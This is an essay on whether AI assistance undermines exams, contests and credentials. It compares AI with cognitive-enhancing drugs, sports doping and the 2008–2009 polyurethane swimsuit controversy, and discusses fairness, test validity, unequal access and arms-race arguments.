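# When AI assistance defeats the purpose of a test, contest or credential

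## What are tests and contests for, and how can help defeat them?

Schools, employers, professional bodies and sports federations set tests and contests to find out what people can do, to reward those who do it well, or to make them better at it. Nearly all have rules about help. Some exams allow calculators and others don't, and a tournament chess player may drink coffee before a game but may not take Ritalin. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, organisers have also had to make rules about artificial intelligence, which can write the essay or solve the problem on its own. They can try to forbid it or let everybody use it. If everybody may use it, using it isn't cheating, but the test or contest may no longer do what its organisers wanted.

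Someone who finishes a marathon well ahead of the field on roller skates has not run a marathon. The example comes from *Enhancing Cognition in the Intellectually Intact* (Whitehouse, Juengst and colleagues, 1997), an article about drugs that might help healthy people think faster or remember more, and writers on the ethics of enhancement have used it ever since. *Enhancement and desert* (Douglas, 2018) gives the usual reading, which is that some activities fulfil their purpose only if people do them in a certain way, and skating is not the way a marathon requires. Many other activities, such as Douglas's examples of landing an airliner and operating on a patient, exist for the sake of an outcome, and an aid that makes the outcome more likely need not detract from them.

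The amount of help matters too. Faber, Savulescu and Douglas (2016) point out in *Why is Cognitive Enhancement Deemed Unacceptable?* that a jetpack might make the ascent of Everest a hollow achievement, but it is much less clear that bottled oxygen or a morning coffee would.

### One task, five jobs

The same task, such as translating a page of a Portuguese contract into English, can serve different purposes. A language school sets it to measure how well a student reads Portuguese. A university with ten applicants for one scholarship sets it to rank them, and needs only their order. A teacher sets it as homework because translating builds the skill, and doesn't need the translation itself. A translators' association sets it for an annual prize, to honour excellent work. A law firm assigns it because it needs the contract in English.

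If everyone uses the same machine translator, the law firm gets its contract sooner. The teacher gets nothing, because the student has skipped the work they would have learned from. The school learns only that its student can operate a translator, and the scholarship committee has little basis for choosing among ten nearly identical pages. Whether the association can still award a meaningful prize depends on whether it meant to honour a fine page of English or a person's feel for both languages. A general verdict on AI in translation tests would therefore be wrong in at least one of these cases.

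Douglas draws a related distinction between the competitor entitled to a medal under the rules and the one most worthy of it, and argues that worthiness depends on what the contest is for. Great innate running ability helps make a runner worthy if the organisers wanted to test that ability, but it may be irrelevant if they wanted to test effort. Most events serve several purposes, and nobody has written down which matters most. A university exam measures what students know, ranks them for employers, and makes them revise for fear of doing badly. An aid can improve such an exam for one purpose while ruining it for another, so two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the aid.

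### Unfair, uninformative, or pointless

Sports officials and philosophers have argued about performance aids for longer than most teachers have, and three of their objections recur in the debate about AI.

People who appeal to a level playing field demand that competitors face the same rules and have comparable access to permitted means. Cheating obviously breaches this demand. Schermer's *On the argument that enhancement is "cheating"* (2008) defines cheating as breaking an internal rule of a competitive practice to gain an unfair advantage, a definition that the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) sets out. Using an aid that the rules allow cannot be cheating in this sense. The rules can also change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) notes that sports regularly adopt new technologies and training methods, and that an enhancement no longer poses a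 fairness problem for participants once it is distributed fairly to all of them.

An aid might offend against the spirit of sport even if every athlete had the same supply. The World Anti-Doping Code uses that phrase for the values that sport should express, and makes it one of the criteria for banning a substance. The remaining objection concerns internal goods, which people can have only by taking part in a practice well, such as the insight a player gains from years of chess. Schermer thinks that the charge of cheating has a real basis here, and that we should ask whether an enhancement can fit into a given practice or will undermine it.

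Researchers who study testing call the attribute that a test should measure the test's construct. They define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score. A high mark on the contract supports the conclusion "this student reads Portuguese" only as long as students get high marks on it by reading Portuguese.

These ideas pick out three ways for a test or contest to fail, and any of them can happen without the others.

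A result can be unfair because candidates had unequal chances to prepare, as when one family pays for two years of private tuition in Portuguese and another can't afford it. The exam may still measure both children accurately, and both may have learned a good deal in preparing for it.

Sometimes we can't learn anything from a result about the people who took part. A lottery is the clearest example, since everyone has the same chance of winning. An exam is almost as uninformative when all the candidates submit the same model's answers, even if they have equal access to the model.

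Help can also make an activity not worth doing. When a student openly hands in a machine's translation as ungraded homework, doing the exercise that way is pointless, even though the student deceives nobody, wrongs no competitors and gets no score that anyone could misread.

Distinguishing these problems matters mostly because they have different remedies. Giving everyone the same access to AI helps with unfairness, but the scores still don't measure the skill being tested. A second, supervised exam shows the examiner what the student can do, but it doesn't replace the practice the student should have gotten from the homework.

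Ordinary people seem to distinguish only partly between unfairness, hollow achievement and undeserved praise. Faber and colleagues asked 94 Americans, none of whom had used such drugs, about a fictional student, Alex, who takes prescription "smart pills" while preparing for exams. About 60% agreed that this was unfair or cheating, 46% agreed that good marks would be a hollow achievement (42% disagreed), and only a third thought that Alex would not deserve praise. But people who held one of these judgments strongly tended to hold the other two, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.78. Unfairness alone accounted for about 36% of the variation in how unacceptable people found the pills. Adding the other two judgments raised that only to 39%, which was not a statistically significant gain.

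The survey doesn't show that fairness is what people really care about, or that universal availability (everyone may use the aid and can get it) would settle most objections. The question was whether it would be unfair for Alex to beat classmates who don't take the pills, which assumes unequal use. Respondents weren't asked what, if anything, would still be wrong if the whole class took them, or whether an employer could still learn anything from Alex's marks.

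### What AI can do with exam questions

By February 2024, an exam full of identical machine answers had become a real possibility, at least for some professional exams. *The AI Cheating Crisis* (Akbari, 2024) cites findings that ChatGPT could pass the US medical licensing exam, the exam for certified public accountants and the bar exam. The public models of late 2026 are much stronger, and someone who forwards them the questions from a written exam, or the problems from a student mathematics or programming contest, can usually expect a high score. An organiser who thinks a particular exam or contest is an exception should try it on a current model first.

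### How far the comparison with doping holds

Several writers have reached for sport to describe this. Akbari's article, an opinion piece in Education Week, uses the phrase "AI doping", compares students' use of ChatGPT with the Festina cycling scandal of 1998, and suggests that education may soon need its own version of the World Anti-Doping Agency. In 2025 an essay in the magazine Compact announced a "new steroid era" after Ohio State University decided that all its students should graduate fluent in AI. The fullest academic version is by Vogel and Esposito, in *Issues in the Ethics of Using Generative AI*. They hold that most uses of generative AI as a source of ideas in scholarly writing resemble illicit doping more than they resemble necessary medicine. Assessed students compete with each other, on their account, and the AI obscures what each of them contributed. (They describe their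 own position as extreme and say that they want to start a debate.)

Drugs that people take to think better are a closer comparison to AI assistance than steroids are. Both are forms of cognitive augmentation, which covers any drug, tool or AI system that raises performance on a mental task. Yet the drugs seem to do little for healthy people. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which reports meta-analyses of modafinil, methylphenidate (Ritalin) and d-amphetamine, noted at the outset that the efficacy of cognitive enhancement was not yet fully established. Another meta-analysis, *Neurocognitive enhancement or impairment*, pooled data from 345 healthy adults and found that prescription stimulants improved accuracy on tests of processing speed by 0.28 of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average person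 to roughly the 61st percentile. It found no change in planning or decision-making, though few studies had measured them. *Enhancement stimulants*, a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall large enough to detect medium-sized effects, found none across many measures of memory, creativity and executive function.

Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, discuss a trial closer to a real contest, in which amateurs played chess against a computer after taking modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo. All three substances raised scores by 3 to 4 percentage points. Caffeine did as well as modafinil and slightly better than methylphenidate, although the World Chess Federation permits caffeine and bans the other two. The players on the drugs took longer over their moves but did not obviously think more deeply, and Mihailov and Savulescu doubt that the extra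 time would help a grandmaster, who already knows how to use the clock. They also cite studies in which methylphenidate improved working memory in people who started out weak and impaired it in people who started out strong.

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, studied harder problems. Participants had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. In this kind of puzzle, the number of combinations quickly becomes too large for anyone to check. Forty people aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions, at least a week apart. In each session they took a single dose of methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, without knowing which, then attempted eight puzzles twice each.

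Participants solved about half of the puzzles, and the drugs made no significant difference to that. They made about seven more moves per attempt on dextroamphetamine than on placebo, and about six more on methylphenidate. On methylphenidate they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they otherwise spent on the hardest. But each move gained them less, their first full knapsack was closer to random, and the value they ended up with was slightly lower.

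Bowman and colleagues also compared how much value each person gained per move with and without the drugs. People who were above average on placebo tended to be below average on a drug, and vice versa; the correlations were −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. If everyone in a contest of efficient puzzle-solving took the same pill, access would be equal, but the ranking might well change. This is one small study of single doses and one kind of puzzle, and the reversal concerns efficiency rather than the chance of a correct answer. Still, it suggests that an aid given to everyone can affect people differently, and that even a weak aid can change a ranking.

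In all of these experiments, though, the person did the thinking. The amateur on modafinil still had to find the moves. By contrast, in March 2016 the company DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo chose its moves, and a DeepMind employee placed the stones on the board. AlphaGo won four of the five games, but nobody thought that the employee had become a great Go player.

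A rough way to tell whether an aid amplifies a performer or replaces them is to imagine a different person using the same aid. A weaker chess player who took the same concentration drug would still play worse games. If someone else had placed AlphaGo's stones against Lee Sedol, the moves would have been the same. In an example from Douglas, an applicant called Acheson comes top in the entrance exam for a doctoral programme because she took a drug that let her concentrate better than anyone else. Even if one thinks she doesn't deserve the place, the committee has still learned that she knows the subject and could probably do as well again with another pill. If she had forwarded the questions to an AI model, her score would have measured the model's ability instead of hers.

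AI can help a candidate without replacing them. A student who has written a proof and asks a model whether step four follows is getting roughly the help a tutor would give. Her classmates who have the same model but no proof are in a different position. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2023) distinguish using AI to enhance human beings from "sheer" intellectual augmentation, which they consider more realistic in the near term. In sheer augmentation, the person and the tool together do better, but the person alone may be no better than before. This is the kind exam boards usually have to deal with. How much of the performance is still the candidate's depends on how the candidate used the tool, which the finished page often doesn't show.

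Drugs and AI also differ in how easily they can be detected, kept out and removed. A drug leaves traces in the body, which is why officials at the 2008 Chess Olympiad could ask the grandmaster Vassily Ivanchuk for a urine sample after a loss. AI leaves no equally dependable trace in an essay, and Akbari dismisses watermarks and AI detectors as easy to fool. However, an invigilator can keep a phone out of a room but can't stop someone from taking a pill at breakfast. An examiner can also take AI away and observe unaided performance at once, whereas a drug takes hours to wear off and muscle built on steroids lasts even longer. But taking AI away doesn't give students a skill they never acquired.

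Akbari considers the old suggestion that sport should level the field by letting all athletes dope, and answers that the resulting arms race would injure them. This objection doesn't carry over to AI that everyone may use, because using a language model does no such bodily harm. Vogel and Esposito offer a substitute when they argue that relying on AI leaves students with less acumen of their own, but that is a claim about learning and needs evidence about learning. The best passage in Akbari's article compares giving up writing because AI can write with giving up strength training because forklifts can lift. This is an argument about the point of an education, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with doping either.

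The general complaint that people who succeed with help deserve their success less is also weaker than it looks. Douglas examines three arguments for it and concludes that each either works only in special circumstances or depends on some other objection to enhancement. Those circumstances plausibly include an aid doing all of the work, but not an aid checking a single step.

The worry about empty scores, by contrast, is stronger for AI than for drugs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that good grades lose value as evidence of learning if students got them by drug-fuelled cramming, but those students have at least studied the material, which students who use AI may not have. The worry about internal goods also grows wherever AI takes over the part of the activity that people were there to do. The worry about fairness is harder to compare. Akbari expects students to feel that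 they can't compete without AI once enough of their classmates use it, and that pressure would remain even if schools dropped every rule against it. But pressure to use a tool is a different grievance from losing to someone who had a better one, and a school that gave all its students the same model would partly address the second grievance but not the first.

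## If everyone has the same AI, is anything still unfair?

The simplest response to complaints about AI in an exam or contest is to let everybody use it. Under Schermer's definition, cheating requires a broken rule, so using a language model is no longer cheating once an exam board permits it. The unfair advantage also disappears if all the candidates have the same model. Schermer thinks cheating is fairly easy to remedy by changing or enforcing the rules, and concludes that it gives no categorical objection to enhancement.

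If the advantage AI gives its users is unfair only because the board's present rule forbids it, then citing that unfairness as a reason to keep the rule is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about doping, where much of the rhetoric takes for granted that sport ought to ban enhancement. In a discussion in Nautilus, the philosopher Robert Sparrow agreed that what counts as cheating depends on the rules, and Julian Savulescu went further and called the rules of sport arbitrary.

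This reply shows that one argument for a ban is bad, but that isn't a good reason to lift a ban. The blog post *Schermer on Enhancement and Cheating (Part One)* (2011) suggests that changing the rules is fine if they are more or less arbitrary, for instance if a sport exists mainly to entertain. Changing them is more of a problem if they single out some human excellence that the contest exists to promote, though that objection concerns the contest's purpose rather than its fairness.

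Not every appeal to fairness is circular. *Swimming's Flip Turn* (Spurrell, 2026), a law article about sports technology, quotes the philosopher James Keating, who held that a special advantage is unfair if one's opponent can't have it. A candidate with a much better model than her neighbour has such an advantage even if the rules allow both of them to use AI. So the argument for universal availability holds only if everyone can actually use the same AI. That still leaves open how the same model affects people of different ability.

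### Three contestants and one model

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe enter a mathematics contest marked out of 100. Without help they would score 40, 60 and 80. The organisers give all three the same AI model, which could affect their scores in several ways.

| Effect of the AI | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Gap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Adds 10 points to every score | 50 | 70 | 90 | 20 |
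| Adds a quarter of the contestant's own score | 50 | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| Closes half the distance to 100 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Replaces every answer with its own, worth 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

A constant boost of 10 points is fair and loses no information, since anyone who knows about it can subtract 10 to recover the old scores. It could still make an exam with a fixed pass mark easier to pass. If the pass mark is 50, Ana now passes, and the examiners have to raise it to 60 to keep the old standard.

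When the boost grows with ability, Chloe's lead over Ana rises from 40 points to 50. Ana may resent this, but the ranking is unchanged and just as informative. Whether this is unfair to Ana depends on why Chloe gains more. If Chloe knows more mathematics and so catches more of the model's mistakes, the contest still rewards mathematics. If she gains more because she has spent a year practising with chatbots, the contest partly rewards that practice, which might have changed the order in a different group of three. If the organisers want to reward skill with chatbots, they should announce it early enough for Ana to practise too.

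If everyone hands in the model's answers, everyone gets 95. Ana and Ben haven't wronged Chloe, who had the same rules and model. The organisers could fairly draw lots for the prize, but the result wouldn't show who is good at mathematics. Chloe can still complain about the organisers, because they invited her to a mathematics contest that didn't test mathematical ability.

In the remaining case, the model closes half the distance between each person's score and a perfect one. This doesn't change who is favored, but it makes upsets more likely. Suppose luck on the day shifts each score independently, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Ben would then beat Chloe about once in 13 contests with AI, compared with about once in 430 without it.

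Some people think an aid is unfair if it brings weaker competitors closer to stronger ones. *Why Floatation Bodysuits Are Unfair* makes this objection to swimsuits that lift a swimmer's sinking legs. John Leonard, then head of the American Swimming Coaches Association, made a similar objection in a letter reproduced in The Science of Sport's *Swimsuit debate* (2009). He wrote that a high-tech suit helps a thin, fit swimmer only a little, while an overweight swimmer wearing one swims "like a young seal", so the same $500 spent on two children buys very different results.

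Unequal gains can't be unfair in themselves, though, because coaching and sleep also help some people more than others, and nobody wants to ban either. A better objection is that the suit hides faults a race should expose. A swimmer with poor body position ought to lose time for it. This objection is mainly about what the result measures, and it also applies to a model that corrects Ana's algebra.

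### Who gains most from the same model?

Most of the recent evidence suggests that AI narrows performance gaps. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI improved the performance of both more and less educated participants, but helped the less educated more. It also cites earlier workplace studies, which generally found that AI helped people more if they started with less skill or experience. For example, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) estimated that AI let customer-support agents resolve 15% more issues per hour on average. Novice and lower-skilled agents gained roughly 30 to 34%, while the most experienced gained little.

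The experiment also hints at what happens when the model replaces the contestant. Participants who relied heavily on AI tended to do well at the task even if they weren't very engaged. In the follow-up, however, only those who had both relied heavily on AI and been highly engaged did substantially better. People weren't randomly assigned to be engaged or not, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that people can get the same good score with quite different amounts of thinking.

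These studies measured output at work, so their findings may not apply to contests. A model that can nearly do the task alone will help a novice most, because an expert has little left to gain. On a problem that is hard for the model, someone who can tell a promising idea from a plausible mistake may gain more. A contest could contain both sorts of problem, and its organisers won't know which effect is stronger until they try it.

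Narrower gaps could make a contest fairer. If Chloe is ahead because her parents paid for years of tuition, a model that brings Ana closer offsets some of that advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests something similar about sport, where enhancements might promote fairness by helping athletes who lack inherited advantages. But the model narrows the gap in their scores without narrowing the gap in their mathematical skill. If the prize is a place on a demanding course, Ana may get the place and then struggle, whereas free tuition would have helped her both to get the place and to keep up with the course.

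### Having access on paper

So far, Ana, Ben and Chloe have had the same AI. A rule that lets everyone use AI doesn't guarantee this. Companies offer access in tiers, from free versions to subscriptions that cost hundreds of dollars a month, and the expensive tiers usually come with stronger models or higher usage limits. Even two people with the same model may have different computing budgets. One has enough for a single attempt at a problem, while the other has the model make a thousand attempts, check them against each other and keep the best. Models have also generally worked better in English than in languages with little written material online.

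These differences will affect results more in some contests than in others. Organisers can roughly estimate the effect by giving their own questions to a free model and to the most expensive one, in every language candidates may use, and marking the answers blind. If the marks are close, paid tiers are a small problem for that exam, but a large gap means that a rule allowing AI gives higher marks to candidates whose families can pay for a better model.

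Giving everyone the same product can still be unfair if some people get a better version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the International Olympic Committee decided to provide all teams at the 2000 Sydney Olympics with the Fastskin, a full-body swimsuit made by Speedo. The encyclopedia treats this as a direct way of dealing with unequal access. But the magazine Distillations reports that, although Speedo made the suit available to every Olympic swimmer, only the athletes it sponsored got one fitted to their own bodies. A school allows a similar inequality when it tells all its pupils to use the same chatbot without asking who pays for which version.

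Some unequal access is nobody's fault. The Encyclopedia's example is a ski team from an equatorial country that has no artificial snow to train on, which people may come to regard as unfortunate rather than unjust. Unequal access to AI in an exam is harder to see this way, because an exam board can often supply a model itself. It could offer one model on its own machines, give every candidate the same amount of use and prohibit all other models. This would deal with differences in subscription tiers and computing budgets, but a candidate who has to work in a poorly supported language would still be at a disadvantage.

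### What if both competitors use it and neither gains?

Even equal access to AI might leave everyone worse off. A scholarship that goes to the best applicant is a positional good, which means that getting it depends on how someone ranks against others, and one applicant can move up the list only if another moves down.

Suppose Dan and Eva are equally good and compete for a scholarship worth 10 units to each. Each can use an aid at a loss of 2 units in money, time or health. If only one of them uses it, that person is certain to win. If both or neither use it, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 units.

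| | Eva does without | Eva uses the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Dan does without** | Dan 5, Eva 5 | Dan 0, Eva 8 |
| **Dan uses the aid** | Dan 8, Eva 0 | Dan 3, Eva 3 |

Dan is 3 units better off if he uses the aid, whatever Eva does, and the same is true for Eva. So they both use it. Each still has an even chance of the scholarship, but each is 2 units worse off than if neither had used it, so both would prefer an effective ban. This is the usual arms-race argument against letting all athletes take drugs, and it holds even if every athlete gets the same drugs at the same price.

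The argument depends heavily on what the aid costs. If the aid is a chatbot that costs 0.1 units, Dan and Eva each end up with 4.9 instead of 5, a loss hardly worth a ban. If it also benefits them apart from the scholarship, for example by improving a report that somebody will read, they may both end up with more than 5. A cheap, safe aid that leaves the rest of the contest unchanged doesn't produce this kind of harmful arms race.

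However, AI may not stay cheap for competitors, because they can nearly always buy more of it. In economist Gordon Tullock's standard model of such contests, a competitor's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. If Dan spends *x* and Eva spends *y*, Dan's expected gain is 10*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. This is highest when 10*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Eva reasons in the same way, so *x* = *y* and both spend 2.5. Together they pay AI companies half the value of the scholarship, and their odds are still even. Real applicants won't follow the formula exactly, but it shows why a limit on use can matter more than the price of a basic subscription.

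Even a free chatbot can leave Dan worse off if he would have learned something by writing his own application essay and now doesn't. If students do lose skill in this way, the arms-race argument applies to AI after all, and to free AI as much as to expensive AI.

Competitive swimmers went through an arms race over an aid that was fairly safe but not cheap. Speedo's LZR Racer, which came out in February 2008, cost $550. It took 30 to 45 minutes to put on, with somebody's help, and it soon lost its compression. Swimmers whose sponsors made other suits had to choose between their contracts and their chances, and Spurrell describes national teams and individuals who broke their contracts. Leonard calculated that a family who bought new suits for every meet could spend $10,000 a year on one child. (He was trying to alarm parents, and most families would presumably have saved the suit for championships.)

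### Why did swimming ban a suit that so many could wear?

FINA (now World Aquatics), swimming's world federation, had approved the Fastskin in 1999. Nine years later the LZR Racer added polyurethane panels, which repelled water and, by most accounts, made swimmers more buoyant. Swimmers wearing it set 23 of the 25 new world records at the 2008 Beijing Olympics and won 94% of the swimming gold medals. Spurrell counts 105 world records for the whole of 2008, while *High-Speed Swimsuits and Their Historical Development in Competitive Swimming* (Trinidad Morales, Tamayo Fajardo and González-García, 2019) gives 108.

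Rival manufacturers then made suits entirely of polyurethane, which were faster still. At the 2009 world championships in Rome, swimmers set 43 world records. The German Paul Biedermann, who had come fifth in the 200 metres freestyle in Beijing, wore one of the new suits and took 0.96 seconds off Michael Phelps's world record in that event. Phelps swam the same race in the LZR Racer.

Trinidad Morales and colleagues cite estimates that performance in the 50 metres freestyle improved by about 1% with the suits of 2000, 1.5 to 3.5% with those of 2008 and 5.5% with those of 2009. They also found that researchers disagree about how the suits worked and how much of the improvement came from them, and a few doubt that the effect was large. Even so, few elite swimmers were willing to race without one.

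FINA tried regulating swimsuits before it banned the non-textile ones. In March 2009 it limited suits' thickness and buoyancy and required manufacturers to make every suit of a given model identical, according to Swimming World's *FINA Releases Information on FINA Bureau Meeting* (2009). In May a FINA commission reviewed 348 suits from 21 manufacturers (FINA, 2009), and FINA approved 202. In June it withdrew nearly all the new limits because it had trouble testing buoyancy efficiently. On 24 July its congress voted 168 to 6 to allow only textile suits, which could reach from navel to knee for men and from shoulder to knee for women. The rule took effect on 1 January 2010, but FINA left existing records in place.

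Elite swimmers had a wide choice of suits before FINA banned them, but they didn't all have equally good ones, so the ban isn't a simple case of forbidding something everyone had. In *Fairness and Performance-Enhancing Swimsuits at the 2009 Swimming World Championships* (2011), Partridge argues that the races in Rome were unfair because some suits were clearly faster than others and not every swimmer used or could get the same types. Dyer's review of 56 publications, *The controversy of sports technology* (2015), also classes the swimsuits as an issue of access and parity of equipment.

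FINA could have dealt with that problem without a ban by choosing one polyurethane suit and giving it to everyone. A reader of The Science of Sport proposed something similar in 2009. He wanted swimming to borrow from motor racing, where officials limit the machinery and then see who uses it best. The blog's Ross Tucker expected the suits to become cheaper, so he doubted that cost was a good reason to ban them outright.

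The federation gave few reasons for its decision. On the day of the vote, it mentioned the new rule in a single line of its press release, reprinted in Swimming World's *FINA Congress Severely Restricts Suit Coverage, Eliminates Non-Textile Suits* (2009), and didn't explain it. After the next meeting of its Bureau, FINA (2009) defined "textile" and set stricter limits on thickness and buoyancy, again without saying why.

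FINA gave its fullest reasons in March, when it introduced its interim limits. It wanted athletes to compete on an equal footing. Its president, Mustapha Larfaoui, spoke of the integrity of the sport and said that the athletes' preparation had to matter most, as Australasian Leisure Management reported. Spurrell also quotes FINA's description of swimming as "essentially based on the physical performance of the athlete". The 168 delegations that voted for a stricter ban in July may have had other reasons. According to Leonard, the American delegation initiated that ban, and the president and the executive director opposed it. Spurrell reads the ban as an attempt both to make competition more equal and to return to the sport's traditions.

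If one aim of the ban was to level the field, it succeeded only in part. Swimmers can now choose a sponsor without giving up their chance of winning. But many of the best textile suits cost between $300 and $650 and often last for two meets. In 2020 USA Swimming banned high-tech suits for children aged twelve and under. The current rules prohibit customised suits but allow "tailor-made" ones if anybody can buy them. Speedo has sold a suit made to the specifications of the American champion Caeleb Dressel, which other swimmers may also buy.

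Partridge has a further objection, which would apply even if every swimmer in 2009 had worn the same suit. Swimmers compete against past records as well as each other, and the record holders of 2007 never had the chance to wear polyurethane. He thinks a ban may be justified to keep such comparisons fair, and that the records from Rome should be marked as different. FINA didn't mark them, so swimmers in textile suits had to try to beat times set in polyurethane.

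Schools and universities have the same problem when they allow AI. If a university lets all its students use AI from 2027, those students are on equal terms with each other, but not with someone who graduated in 2019 and applies for the same job. An employer who compares their grades will be unfair to the earlier graduate unless the transcripts show which rules applied. Printing the rules on the transcript costs almost nothing and is a much smaller step than a ban.

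Other complaints about the suits had little to do with who could get them. Phelps's coach, Bob Bowman, noticed that swimmers' strokes were changing because they no longer had to work to stay high in the water. The double Olympic champion Britta Steffen, who wore one of the polyurethane suits herself, said it took away the pain of the last few metres. If FINA had given every swimmer in Rome the same suit, the races would have been fairer, but all the swimmers would have been spared the pain and the work.

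## Does the "spirit of sport" explain what is lost?

If FINA had given every swimmer in Rome the same polyurethane suit, people who still disliked the suits would have needed an objection other than unfairness. Anti-doping officials face the same problem with any drug that is cheap and safe enough for every athlete to use. They answer that some aids violate the spirit of sport even if everyone has them.

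The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) has put this answer into the World Anti-Doping Code, the rulebook that Olympic sports follow. WADA considers a substance or method for its Prohibited List if it meets any two of three criteria: it enhances or could enhance performance, it endangers or could endanger the athlete's health, or its use violates the spirit of sport. WADA also lists anything that can mask the use of other prohibited drugs. A steroid that builds muscle and damages the heart qualifies on the first two criteria alone. WADA needs the spirit of sport criterion to ban a drug that enhances performance without endangering health, which is the kind of drug most like a chatbot in an exam.

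The official definition is about to change slightly. WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* defines the spirit of sport as the ethical pursuit of "human excellence", with athletes devoting themselves to perfecting their natural talents. WADA approved a new version in December 2025, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the government agency Sport Integrity Australia. The *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) replaces "human excellence" with "athletic excellence" but keeps the references to dedication and natural talents.

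The list of values after the definition has changed more. In 2021 WADA included health and respect for rules among the values that make up the spirit of sport. A dangerous drug therefore seemed to meet two criteria at once, because harming an athlete's health also violated the spirit of sport. And once WADA had banned a drug, taking it violated that spirit simply because it broke a rule. WADA has now moved both values to a separate list for anti-doping programmes. According to WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, the rewritten rationale follows recommendations from its education and ethics teams. The rationale is still partly circular, because it ends with the statement that doping is contrary to the spirit of sport, and WADA defines doping as a breach of its own rules.

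WADA alone decides whether a substance meets the criteria. For performance and health, the 2021 text refers to "medical or other scientific evidence, pharmacological effect or experience". From 2027, WADA will judge both criteria itself after consulting an expert group, a change it describes as a clarification. It has always judged the spirit of sport itself, and athletes can't challenge the result.

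### Talents and gifts

WADA's definition is close to the view of Thomas Murray, an American bioethicist who used to chair its ethics panel. In *Good Sport* (2018), Murray argues that people value sport for the virtuous perfection of natural talents, with virtues including courage and persistence. The people who write a sport's rules choose which differences between athletes should decide the result. Paralympic officials, for example, group swimmers by impairment so that the most talented and best trained swimmer wins, rather than the one with the mildest impairment. If every swimmer took a drug, results would also depend on how strongly each swimmer's body responded to it, which has nothing to do with talent for swimming or with training.

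The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Murray's work among the discussions that moved the doping debate beyond individual choices. An athlete who takes a drug may harm nobody else directly but still help undermine a practice that many people share.

The political philosopher Michael Sandel gives talent even more weight. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), he points out that nobody thinks a mediocre basketball player deserves more acclaim than Michael Jordan for training harder. So people must admire more than effort, and the trouble with enhancement can't just be that it saves effort. Sandel's deeper worry is that athletes who redesign their bodies are trying to master something they should appreciate as a gift. He also thinks the more a baseball player relies on drugs, the more our admiration shifts from the player to his pharmacist.

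Only one of these complaints fits AI well. A student who uses a chatbot hasn't redesigned herself, so it is hard to accuse her of failing to appreciate her gifts. But if the chatbot wrote her essay, a reader who admires the essay should admire the company that built the chatbot, much as Sandel says we should admire the pharmacist.

### Is the idea too vague to use?

WADA's new rationale lists thirteen values that sport reflects or athletes demonstrate, from solidarity and discipline to "fun and joy". These values explain little of what is lost when an athlete dopes. A cyclist who injects EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells, may still show plenty of courage and discipline. If all his rivals inject it too, he need not be dishonest with any of them.

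Altitude tents show the difficulty in practice. The thin air in a tent makes a sleeping athlete produce more red blood cells. In 2006 WADA's ethics panel, which Murray chaired, concluded that such devices violated the spirit of sport, largely because athletes don't have to do anything to benefit from them, but WADA decided not to ban them. In *Why We Should Allow Performance Enhancing Drugs in Sport* (2004), Julian Savulescu, Bennett Foddy and Matthew Clayton had already asked why athletes may raise their red cell count by training on a mountain or sleeping in a tent, but not by taking EPO.

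Defenders can reply that judges apply vague terms such as "reasonable care" every day, and that people who disagree about altitude tents can still agree that a hidden motor in a bicycle is out of place. That is a fair point, but judges make "reasonable care" more precise by giving reasons in one case after another, and losing parties can appeal. WADA has ruled out challenges, so nobody outside it can force it to make the "spirit of sport" more precise in the same way.

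The panel's reason for objecting to the tents is more useful than the phrase "spirit of sport" itself. An aid that works while the athlete does nothing contributes to the result without requiring any skill from the athlete. The same reasoning makes sense for AI. It would count against a model that writes the whole answer, and much less against one that asks a student questions until she finds the answer herself.

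### Why admire people for their genes?

The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö objects to admiring athletes for their natural talent. In *Is Our Admiration for Sports Heroes Fascistoid?* (1998), he argues that people who admire winners for their strength also tend to feel contempt for the weak, even if they don't notice it. On this view, a sport that celebrates natural talent honours people for genes they got by luck.

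Savulescu, Foddy and Clayton give the example of Eero Mäntyranta, a Finnish cross-country skier who won Olympic gold medals in the 1960s. He had an inherited mutation that gave him far more red blood cells than most people. Today, officials would ban a skier who used EPO to reach the same level, but not one born with the mutation. If the aim is to reward what athletes do rather than what they inherit, this looks backwards.

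Murray can argue that sport, like music, shows what people make of abilities they didn't choose, without claiming that athletes deserve their talents. Sports also limit the effects of the genetic lottery where they would make a contest dull. Boxers fight in weight classes, for example, and nobody concludes from this that small boxers should take growth hormone. Sandel would accept that we admire natural gifts, since he thinks we should.

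I think neither side's case is complete. Tännsjö's objection, if it succeeds, applies to any admiration of elite athletes, and it supports drug use only if drugs make athletes more equal.

People with the best genes could take the drugs too, and we can't assume they would gain less from them. But "natural talent" can't by itself explain why Mäntyranta's extra red cells belonged in the sport when a rival's extra red cells from drugs would not.

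Savulescu, Foddy and Clayton favour legal doping because they think bans fail, but they also argue that doping can express the spirit of sport. A horse race finds the fastest horse, and the horse has no say in how it is prepared. Human athletes use judgement to choose how to train and what to eat. On this view, choosing a drug wisely is also an exercise of reason, and therefore an expression of the human spirit.

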